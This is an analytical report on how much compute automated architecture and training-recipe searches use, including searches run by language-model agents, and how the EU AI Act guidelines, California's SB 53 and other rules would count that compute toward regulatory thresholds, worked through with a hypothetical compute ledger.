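The estimate converted the hours to energy and emissions using average figures for data centres and the American power supply. But the search had ranked designs on a proxy task that needed less compute, with a smaller model and less text at each step.

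| Assumption | Strubell and colleagues | Actual search | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in each trial | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 times too high |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times too high |
| Processor | P100 GPU | TPU v2, a Google chip | 3.3 times too high |
| Data-centre energy overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg | Almost none |

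Only the model and the batch size change the number of operations, while the other differences affect time, energy or emissions. Together, those two would have made a FLOP estimate based on the same misreading nearly 19 times too high, rather than 88 times. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the search used 2.91 × 10^21 FLOP, based on the measured speed of 200 chips running for 6.8 days.

Strubell and colleagues had nearly the right machine time. Another row of their cost table gives 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2 chip, and the later paper gives 32,633. They could not convert those hours into emissions because Google had not published the chip's power use, so the GPU version became the famous number. They also called for a hardware-independent measure of training, such as the number of operations until the model stops improving. That would have made the choice of processor irrelevant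 to the dispute, but it would not have corrected the mistake about the proxy.

Patterson and colleagues are not neutral, since most of them worked at Google and they included the people who ran the search. Outsiders can't check the chip-hours, but they can check the correction for the proxy task against the original paper, and the lower estimate is much better supported than the higher one. Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered across several subsections of the original paper, and conclude that researchers should measure and report their own costs instead of leaving others to estimate them.

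The number of candidates would also have misled a reader, because the search tried 15,000 designs but stopped more than 13,000 of them at the first checkpoint. Training them all for as long as the best ones would have taken 3.6 billion steps instead of 979 million. Afterwards, the team trained the 20 best designs for 300,000 steps each, a total of 6 million steps, or 0.6% of the search. Validation therefore added little to the total, unlike in the invented example above, where repeated searches and tuning made up most of it.

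### One search, many models

The two papers also disagree about what to compare the search with. Strubell and colleagues list the search under the heading of training one model, and note that it improved the best translation score by only 0.1 points for at least $150,000 of computing. Patterson and colleagues answer that developers run a search once for each type of problem and set of possible designs, and reuse the result. They compare the search to simulations that improve the design of an LED light bulb, which nobody would count in full against every bulb.

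Spreading the compute used in a one-off search over later uses in this way is called amortising it. Whether the search saves compute overall depends heavily on what people train afterwards. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 1.03 × 10^19 FLOP, so the search used about 280 times as much compute as one run of the model it found. The standard Transformer of similar accuracy takes 1.61 × 10^19 FLOP. At that size, developers would need to train the new model about 500 times to save as much compute as the search used.

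Google then used the design in Meena, a chatbot whose training took 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP. The search took 2.6% as much. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the new design saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions on Meena alone, about 15 times what the search emitted. This estimate looks somewhat generous, because it implies that a standard Transformer would have needed about 50% more energy than Meena did, while their measurements on the translation model imply about 33% more. With the lower figure, the saving is 32 tonnes, or ten times the search's emissions. Both savings are estimates, because nobody trained a standard version of Meena.

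A design also has limited time to save as much compute as the search for it used. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the Evolved Transformer was about 1.3 times faster than the original Transformer at equal quality. In 2021 another search found Primer, which was 4.2 times faster. An estimate that spread the first search's compute over ten years of expected use would have been too optimistic.

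Human-directed research also involves hidden compute use. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own projects, a model for analysing sentence structure. Over 172 days the project ran 4,789 jobs and used 9,998 GPU-days, about 2,000 times the compute time of training one such model. The count includes jobs that crashed after as little as three minutes. A team with ordinary logs can therefore account for at least the GPU time of a whole project after it ends.

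Patterson and colleagues agree that the final run does not account for all the compute used, but they doubt that anyone could verify claims about preliminary work. They would rather have researchers document the final run well and perhaps estimate the rest with a rule of thumb. The evidence for a rule of thumb is poor, because the ratio of preliminary compute to final training compute varies widely. It was about 1 for an automated search they cite, about 280 for the Evolved Transformer at its original size, and about 2,000 for the sentence-analysis project.

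### Searches run by language models

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models invent designs instead of choosing from a fixed set. The system searched for better forms of linear attention, which takes less compute than the standard mechanism language models use to relate distant words. It ran 1,773 experiments on small models, tested about 150 of the resulting designs at a larger size, and trained the best five at a still larger size. The paper reports about 10,000 GPU-hours for the first stage and 20,000 in total.

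The paper gives enough detail to estimate the operations with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule:

| Stage | Models trained | Parameters | Tokens each | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| Verification | about 150 | 340 million | 1 billion | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Large-scale test | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5.9 × 10^20 |

The total is about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The five largest runs account for more than half of it. Exploration makes up about a fifth of the FLOP but half of the GPU-hours, probably because very small models leave much of a chip idle. Reports in GPU-hours and in FLOP would therefore give quite different impressions of where the compute went.

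ASI-Arch's main result is 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures, meaning designs that beat the chosen baselines in the 340-million-parameter test. The number grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But the number of designs that beat a fixed baseline can keep growing without the best design improving.

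The best of the five finalists scored 0.97 points above the main baseline, DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 above it. On average, the finalists gained 0.77 points on the tests used during the search and 0.29 on tests the search had not used. Xu and colleagues argue that the 0.29-point gain rules out overfitting. It suggests that some of the gain is real, but selection bias would also produce a drop like this.

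The case for amortising the search cost is weaker here than for the Evolved Transformer, because all five finalists train more slowly than DeltaNet, processing 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second at the largest size. They may still be worth using for their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 wrote the designs, o3 checked the code and analysed results, and GPT-4.1 screened out duplicates and fixed failed runs. The main text and experimental setup give no token counts or inference costs for this work, but a rough estimate is possible. One exploration run used 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to process 600,000 tokens at two operations per active parameter per token. The agents in FML-bench used roughly 9,000 to 23,000 tokens per step, which would add 2% to 4% to the run's compute. ASI-Arch probably used more, because it made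 several calls per experiment and o3 writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the estimate could be off by a large factor.

Rejected proposals add to the compute used for inference. In a later comparison with a different language model, 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid result, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system given the same model and 120 attempts. Two searches with the same number of completed experiments could therefore have made very different numbers of attempts. The revised paper includes several extra searches of 120 results or attempts each, and it is unclear whether the 20,000 GPU-hours cover them.

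*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a more recent search in the same field, in which 16 AI researchers, all instances of GPT-6 Astra with high reasoning effort, shared a budget of 80 research iterations. They searched with models of about 150 million parameters, and the team scaled the best design up to 1.3 billion. An iteration may not correspond to exactly one training run, but 80 is far fewer than 1,773. If better models need fewer trials because they reason more about each one, compute will move from training to inference, and an account that omits inference will miss a growing share of the compute used in the search.

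### Training recipes and AlphaEvolve

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, let agents edit whole training programs, with each agent responsible for one area, such as the optimiser or the data. The three main searches produced 1,197 submissions, and control experiments produced another 600. People set up the tasks, prompts and roles beforehand but did not choose or repair any submission during a search.

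The paper documents its trials well. The log records each submission's hypothesis, a summary of the code change, the score, the timing and the reason for any failure. On one task, Parameter Golf, each submission could train for up to ten minutes on eight GPUs, so the 900 submissions in the main search used at most 1,200 GPU-hours of training, and the 600 controls at most another 800. At 40% utilisation, one full-length run uses about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, equivalent to 9.5 million tokens of inference with the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model. Inference is likely to matter much less here than in ASI-Arch's exploration stage.

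Ning and colleagues count submissions, which can differ from training runs. Of the 1,197 submissions, only 637 produced a valid measurement. The rest crashed, ran over budget or broke another rule, and many of them will have used compute before failing. On the image-classification task, the team timed the starting program with ten seeds. If they did the same for each submission, the 97 submissions on that task took up to 970 training runs. The totals also leave out two earlier searches of 91 submissions each, which the team kept only to study the variety of proposals.

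These results show why Lindauer and Hutter want performance reported against compute. The main Parameter Golf search lowered the error measure from 1.0810 to 1.0722 in 900 submissions, but it had already reached 1.0731 after 200. The last 700 submissions produced about a tenth of the improvement. Agents that could not see earlier results did worse, reaching only 1.0774 with 200 submissions each.

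Most of the progress on this task came before the agents started. They began with the best public entry, which scored 1.0810, while the organisers' simple baseline scored 1.2244. Earlier contestants had improved the score by about 16 times as much as the agents did, and the agents' total does not include those contestants' compute.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer programs, works on a similar principle but often involves no training. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic evaluator. Language models then write modified versions, and the system stores the best correct ones in a database for further modification. A search for a better encryption routine uses inference and test runs but no training, while a search that modifies part of a training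 program may require a training trial for each test.

One reported AlphaEvolve result can come from several searches. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a typical workflow of a small run, a check on held-out measures, debugging, and then a larger run. AlphaEvolve was designing probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and it closed about half of the gap in test error between the baseline and the best possible probe. Counting only the last run would leave out the small run that made it work, much as a single GPU-day figure for an architecture search leaves out the tuning. People also do some of the work themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

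A search that speeds up the training of a very large model could quickly save more compute than it used. Cutting 1% of the operations from a 10^25 FLOP run would save 10^23 FLOP, enough for 34 searches the size of the Evolved Transformer's. But many of the changes such systems find make the same calculations run faster, which saves chip time and money and leaves the FLOP count unchanged. A developer may also use the saved time for more training, as Ning and colleagues' agents did on a language-model task. One agent found a faster way to run the attention mechanism, and later agents used the spare minutes to train on more text, which increased training compute within the same time limit. The search went on to raise the benchmark score from 0.162 to 0.224.

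### What carries over to regulation

The end-to-end formula also works well for AI systems that propose their own training changes. A regulator that wants to know the full compute behind a model could ask for separate figures for the search, validating candidates, tuning the search method, and the final run. For an agent, tuning would include the early runs that its developers used to get the instructions and evaluator working. The proposing system's inference needs its own line, because the older checklists were written when there was no reason to expect it to be large.

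The Evolved Transformer dispute also supports asking developers for the model size and the amount of data in each group of trials. Without these numbers, a count of trials or steps is too easy to misread, and even a careful team overestimated the work by a factor of 19. Developers have the numbers in their configuration files, and an outsider can use them to calculate the number of operations without knowing the chip or the data centre.

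GPU-days work for comparing two methods on the same hardware, but they are a poor unit for a legal threshold because the threshold would allow more computation with every new generation of chips. Reporting only the compute used to find a design is also unsuitable, because it excludes the final training run. Researchers leave that run out because it takes about the same compute for every method they compare, but a regulator needs to count it because it is usually the largest single item and the one most closely linked to the model's capabilities.

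Amortising the search is reasonable for judging whether it was worth its energy, but makes little sense as a measure of risk. If ten developers use the same recipe, each could count only a tenth of the search, even though each of their models benefits from all of it. That share would also keep falling after release as more people adopted the recipe, while the models already in use stayed the same. Counting the full search towards every model has the opposite problem, because adding up the models' totals would count the same operations ten times.

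Researchers try to make search methods reach the same result with less compute, so search compute alone is weak evidence of risk. Suppose one developer finds a recipe in 100 trials and another needs 10,000 to find the same one. If their final runs are identical, their models are equally capable and presumably equally risky, yet only the less efficient developer might exceed a threshold on total compute. Search compute is more useful alongside the final run's compute and a measure of how much the search improved the result.

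## What current rules and standards count

Current rules and proposals differ on which parts of a search count toward a model's training compute. A hypothetical ledger for one model illustrates the differences.

### A ledger for one model

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, after a search in which an AI system proposed most of the changes to the training recipe. The developer then retrains the model three times before release.

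| Item | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 7.8 × 10^24 | 66% |
| Three retraining rounds | 9 × 10^23 | 8% |
| 4,000 small trials | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4% |
| 40 mid-size trials | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Full-size run abandoned at 30% | 2.34 × 10^24 | 20% |
| Inference of the proposing system | 8 × 10^21 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 1.18 × 10^25 | |

The final run and the retraining rounds produced the released weights and together took 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total for all six items is above it.

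The model's legal status could depend on whether the abandoned run counts, even though nobody used its weights. Adding only that run to the compute behind the released weights gives 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Adding the thousands of trials and the inference instead gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

The inference figure is tiny, even though it is generous. At two operations per parameter per token, a system with 100 billion active parameters could use that much compute to process 40 billion tokens. This is about 10 million tokens per trial, more than 400 times what the agents in FML-bench used per step.

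### The EU AI Act and its two definitions

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, describes cumulative compute as covering work meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

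Neither passage mentions experiments. A small trial seems to fit the recital because the developer runs it in the hope of improving the final model, but the trial trains a different model that nobody will deploy.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) goes into more detail. Paragraph 118 defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model. (Cross-references elsewhere in the guidelines give the paragraph numbers as 115 and 116.)

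The narrow definition, based on parameter updates, gives 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the ledger. This definition applies to the test for whether a model is general-purpose, which the Commission sets at more than 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The model in the ledger is well above the threshold, whichever definition the developer uses.

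The definition also matters to other companies that modify the model. Under paragraph 63, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Without the original developer's search, that compute is 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the limit is 2.9 × 10^24. If the search is counted and the original is classed as a systemic-risk model with 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit rises to 3.9 × 10^24. Other companies could then use more compute to retrain the model before they took on a provider's duties.

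### What the guidelines count and exempt

Under the European Commission's general rule for the cumulative definition, providers should account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". On its own, this rule would cover a small trial that found a better learning rate for the final run. The annex lists examples of what to count and what to leave out. The last column below is an interpretation of how each example applies to a search.

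| Compute | Treatment | Effect on a search |
|---|---|---|
| Direct updates to the model's weights | Counts | Covers the final run and retraining |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | Covers the proposing system's inference when it writes such data |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts it from | Counts | Covers a trial whose weights survive |
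| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Exempt | Excludes the same inference if the data is public |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations | Exempt | Unclear for scores that decide which changes to keep |
| Work that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans" | Exempt | Excludes experiments that only taught people something |
| Training parent models for distillation, or auxiliary models such as reward models | Exempt | Probably excludes the proposing system's own training |
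| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Exempt | No special effect |

The guidelines exempt diagnostic work only if it is "purely" diagnostic. Evaluating a finished model measures how good it is without changing it. In a keep-or-discard loop, the evaluation also helps improve the model, because it determines what goes into the next version. The guidelines don't address this use of evaluations.

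The rule for private synthetic data is the best argument for counting discarded trials. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10. The same reasoning could apply to 100 trials run to find one good training recipe. But the exemption for human lessons covers exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, as well as failed experiments in generating synthetic data. The annex has no example in which an AI system chose between training runs.

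The final run and the retraining rounds clearly count. The trials are exempt if they contributed only by teaching people something, but whether they count is unsettled if the AI system used their results to choose the next change.

The abandoned run could go either way, depending on what happened to it:

- If the final run started from the abandoned run's weights, the guidelines count both runs. The total is then at least 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.
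- If engineers found a fault, corrected it and started again with new weights, the exemption for human lessons seems to fit. The Commission's examples are research projects and data experiments, though, and a failed production run is neither.
- If a hardware failure ended the run and nobody learned anything from it, the run contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. The general rule would not cover it, so the developer would not need an exemption.

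The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the developer does not have separate duties for each of the 4,040 trial models. The exclusion does not determine whether the trial models' compute counts toward the total for the model that follows.

The guidelines also start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, which may come after "smaller experimental training runs". The lifecycle determines how long duties such as documentation and risk assessment last. It doesn't fully determine which compute counts, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts even if the developer generated the data before pre-training began. It is also hard to classify a full-size run that was abandoned as a smaller experiment.

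### When the total matters, and how firm the rules are

Providers have to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Suppose the developer in the ledger has finished all its trials, abandoned the first full-size run, and not yet started the final one. If everything counts, it has already used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the planned final run would bring the expected total to 1.09 × 10^25. It would have to notify the Commission before starting that run, although the actual total would not pass the 10^25 threshold until the run was 88% complete.

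If only the compute behind the released weights counts, the developer doesn't have to notify at that stage. It must still track its compute, and it could run four more retraining rounds of the same size without having to notify. Recital 111 refers to work done before deployment, but under the guidelines providers should monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release.

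Passing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. In deciding, the Commission considers the model's actual or expected capabilities and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The developer in the ledger could point out that its total is only 18% over and that a fifth of that total went into a failed run. But the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which could include a model that became unusually capable through a good search.

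A provider that fails to notify because it left out compute that should have counted risks a fine, while one that includes too much can still argue that its model does not belong in the class. A cautious developer with this ledger would probably notify and explain the abandoned run, though it would have to meet the extra duties at least until the Commission accepted its argument.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They matter in practice because the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to its summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. CADE's *European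 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them. The first answers to questions like those in the ledger may therefore come in private.

On 1 May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 version. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the amendment responded to problems such as missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also says the Commission has not yet requested a formal European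 standard for general-purpose models, so no such standard for counting their compute is being prepared.

The threshold may change sooner than the counting method. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal note listed a threshold review among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite calls from experts and EU governments. A higher threshold would take the ledger's model out of the disputed range, but a larger model could then raise the same questions.

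### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model. The final run and the three retraining rounds fit this wording well.

The California text does not mention experiments done before the original training run. The most natural reading excludes them, because each listed item either creates a model or modifies one. But the list of what the total includes may not be exhaustive, so a court or regulator could read it more broadly. It is less clear whether discarded retraining branches count, because the developer modified an existing model but the released model does not contain that modification.

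None of these questions affects the ledger under SB 53, because even the full total is only about 12% of the California threshold. If every item were ten times larger, the released weights would account for 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the full total would be 1.18 × 10^26, so the California threshold would lie between them, as the EU threshold does now. On the natural reading, the larger model would still fall outside SB 53.

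New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and amendments have brought it close to the California law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers the cumulative compute used for training, with the threshold set by decree at 10^26. "Cumulative" suggests that more than one phase of training counts, but leaves unclear whether separate experiments do. The word caused the same problem in the EU, and the Commission needed an annex to explain it.

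### Proposals that leave out discarded work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published guidance on measuring training compute in 2024. The guidance excludes discarded training branches, so the total stays close to the compute that shaped the released weights, which is also the quantity developers can most easily compare between models.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, build on that guidance. They describe it as a consensus among several leading developers that needs additions to cover "cumulative" compute in the EU sense. Their study does not represent the Commission's position. For any technique whose status is unclear, they propose two questions:

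1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the compute counts. Otherwise it does not.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the test needs the question about inputs. For each move, searching through possible future positions took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took about 10^11. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the search because the positions depended on the network's current skill and would be much less useful for training another model.

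They treat reusable material differently. In one method of training a model on preferences, the developer generates answers to a set of prompts, and another model grades them. Other developers could use the same graded answers, so the compute for producing them does not count, but the compute for running the model on them during training does. The Commission's guidelines are stricter here because they count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible.

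Under this test, whether the compute for an AI-run search counts depends on what the AI does. If the system tries out learning rates on small models, the trials do not count, because another developer could use the recipe it finds. If it examines the large model's current mistakes and chooses the next training examples to correct them, the compute for that choice probably does count. Erben and colleagues list active learning, in which the model's current performance determines what data it trains on next, as an example of compute to include.

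Suppose the system makes ten copies of the current model, trains each one differently and keeps the best. Nine of the ten runs are discarded branches, which the study explicitly excludes. Yet all ten started from the current model, and the developer needed their scores to choose between them. The two questions are mainly about what goes into a weight update, so a choice between finished versions counts for little under them.

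The study's other criteria are less clear. It allows compute to be excluded when it does not update the final weights, when its outputs never feed into the final model's training, or when the developer could do the work at any time without affecting the result. A trial that determines the learning rate for the final run has to come before that run, so it fails the last condition. The study doesn't say whether compute must meet one of these conditions or all of them. It explicitly excludes "discarded branches or failed experiments", which suggests that such trials don't count, but an experiment that succeeded and shaped the recipe may not qualify as failed.

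The reasons for drawing the boundary narrowly are mostly practical. Erben and colleagues want a rule that developers can apply consistently without tracking every small computation. They would let a developer leave out of detailed tracking any techniques that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. The three retraining rounds are about 10% of the compute behind the released weights, so on one reading the developer could report only the final run's 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

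They also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The model in the ledger would be far below that threshold no matter which items were counted.

### The proposal to count the whole project

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting the whole development project and call the usual exclusions loopholes. They worry that developers will arrange or label their work to stay under a threshold. If discarded branches do not count, a developer has a reason to move compute into branches it can later describe as discarded. Counting the whole project removes that reason, and no one has to decide what each experiment contributed.

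The table applies the main boundaries to the ledger. It assumes that the final run started with new weights and that the proposing system did not write or choose training examples for the large model.

| Item | Commission guidelines | SB 53, natural reading | Erben and colleagues | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Retraining rounds | Count | Count | Count | Count |
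| Small and mid-size trials | Exempt if only people learned from them; otherwise unsettled | Not mentioned | Left out | Count |
| Abandoned run | Probably exempt, but not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out | Counts |
| Proposing system's inference | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out | Counts |
| Total in FLOP | 8.7 × 10^24 to 1.18 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |

Counting the whole project can penalise the less efficient of two developers with equally capable models, as with the searches of 100 and 10,000 trials. With the same recipe and data but no failed run, the ledger's total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

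If the search is left out, a better recipe can also bring a model below the EU threshold without making it less capable. Suppose that, to produce an equally good model, the old recipe would have needed 20% more compute in the final run than the one the trials found. The final run and retraining would have taken 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP with the old recipe, enough to pass the threshold, but take 8.7 × 10^24 with the new one. Counting the trials and inference does not solve this problem, because a good search saves more compute than it uses. Here it raises the total only to 9.5 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

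Casper, Bailey and Schreier have a stronger case when a developer can choose between two ways of using the same compute. Suppose the developer replaces the last retraining round with ten parallel branches of 3 × 10^23 FLOP each. If it keeps only the best branch, its total stays at 8.7 × 10^24. If it averages the weights of all ten, every branch counts under both the Commission's guidelines and the Joint Research Centre study, and the total rises to 1.14 × 10^25. The amount of training is the same, but averaging takes the model over the EU threshold. A developer close to the limit would therefore have a regulatory reason to select one branch, even if averaging produced a better or safer model.

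## Whether lessons learnt by an AI are exempt

Paragraph 122 of the European Commission's guidelines is the main obstacle to counting discarded trials. It exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and its two examples are exploratory research and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. An AI-run search fits the exemption's wording less well, because an AI system reads the results and makes the changes.

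The argument for counting trials run by an AI has four steps:

1. Providers must, as a general rule, account for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.
2. The exemption applies only if the lessons from that compute reach the model through humans alone.
3. In an AI-run search, the lessons reach the model through an AI system.
4. The compute used in the search therefore counts.

This is an interpretation of the guidelines, and no authority has ruled on it. In October 2026, a limited search of official guidance and legal scholarship found no statement on the question, though one may exist. CADE's summary of the AI Office's questions and answers mentions the compute threshold, fine-tuning by other companies, open-source models and incident reports, but not experiments run by an AI.

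### The exclusion in the consultation draft

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier working draft from April 2025, limited cumulative compute to activities that are part of the model's training or feed directly into it. It excluded work done before the large pre-training run, including research and development, prototyping, smaller test runs and hyperparameter tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate). Under that wording, trials run before pre-training would have been exempt whether a person or an AI system directed them.

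The final version came out three months later without that list. The exemption now depends on how an experiment helped the model instead of when it took place. The Commission may have decided to narrow the exclusion after reading the consultation responses, or it may have meant to keep the same exclusion and assumed that people do the research. A footnote in the guidelines explains why the threshold for general-purpose models rose between the two versions, but the annex gives no reason for the new treatment of experiments.

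### Testing the argument

The general rule is broad enough to cover most trials, but it is the Commission's interpretation of a short legal text that does not mention experiments. In April, the AI Office proposed excluding experiments under the same text, so the law does not clearly require the broader rule. The Court of Justice could still prefer the narrower one.

Some trials also contribute very little. If a search finds its best recipe in trial 400 of 1,000, the last 600 trials don't change the final run. They give the developer some assurance that no better recipe was close by, but that is a weak reason to say they contributed to the model's capabilities.

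The second step is harder to defend because "lessons learnt by humans" is ambiguous. Read literally, the phrase makes human learning a condition of the exemption. It can also be read as distinguishing lessons, which only affect what the developer does next, from data and weights, which go into the model. On that reading, "by humans" just describes who was doing research in 2025. The Commission's two examples fit the second reading well, since neither passes any data or weights to the model. Erben and colleagues' reason for leaving out discarded experiments also doesn't depend on who learns from them. They regard such experiments as contributing to the general progress of the field, much as earlier research does, rather than directly to one model.

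Two points favour the literal reading. The Commission could have written "only through lessons learnt" and stopped there, and lawyers usually assume that each word in a rule has a purpose. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions narrowly.

The literal reading, though, covers much more than AI agents. In an ordinary tuning job, a script might train the same small model with 20 different learning rates and pass the rate that gave the lowest error to the next job, without anyone needing to look at the results. If the exemption requires a human to learn something, the compute for this tuning counts too, although the consultation draft had excluded it by name. It seems unlikely that the Commission meant to make such a large change without mentioning it.

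It is also unclear what counts as "exploratory research". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the AI Act distinguishes scientific research and development from product-oriented research but defines neither. If "exploratory" means something close to scientific, a search for the best settings for one company's next model might not qualify, even when people run it. Under EU data-protection law, scientific research has a broader meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, so by that meaning the same search would probably qualify. However, the guidelines introduce exploratory research with "such as", so it is only an example, and the condition for exemption is still that the compute helps through lessons learnt by humans.

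Whether the lessons pass through an AI depends on how the search works. An agent like Karpathy's reads a log of earlier results while its own weights stay fixed. Even if this doesn't count as learning, the search isn't exempt, because the exemption requires humans to learn. It also makes little difference if a person reads the log the next morning. The agent has already used the results by then, and the word "only" suggests that the exemption is lost if the lessons pass through anything besides humans.

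Paragraph 122 gives only examples, so compute can be exempt without matching any of them. The Commission adds that the list may change as technology evolves and that every case needs its own assessment. A provider could therefore accept that its search falls outside the human-lessons example and still argue that the search is similar enough to be exempt.

The exemption's wording suggests that AI-run trials should be counted, although its likely purpose is a reason to leave them out. Counting them is probably safer for a developer, since it is hard to be confident that the Commission would ignore the word "humans" in its own text, but the question is not settled.

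### 100 samples and 100 trials

The Commission's rule for private synthetic data counts the compute for all 100 samples when a developer keeps only 10, because that compute "was necessary to create the selected 10". Strictly speaking, each of the 10 could have been created without the other 90, which the developer needed only to find out which samples were best. The example is therefore about selection, which is also the reason for training 100 variants of a model and keeping one.

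Choosing among variants is most like choosing among samples when all 100 variants start from the current version of the model and the developer continues from the best one. The developer keeps the best variant's weights, just as it keeps the 10 samples, and paragraph 121 already counts the compute behind weights carried over into the final model. That paragraph does not mention the 99 rejected variants. If rejected samples count because the developer had to compare them with the ones it kept, it seems that rejected variants should count for the same reason.

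The comparison is weaker for small trials that only identify a good setting, such as a learning rate. The 10 chosen samples go into the training data and change the model's weights, whereas a learning rate is a single number that another developer could use without repeating the trials.

The amounts of compute also differ greatly. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP to generate 100 samples of 1,000 tokens each. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 56 billion tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP, so 100 trials of that size take about 10^23 FLOP, or 5 million times as much as the samples. The Commission may have been willing to count rejected samples partly because they rarely affect a model's total. The example doesn't show that the Commission would accept the same rule for something so much larger.

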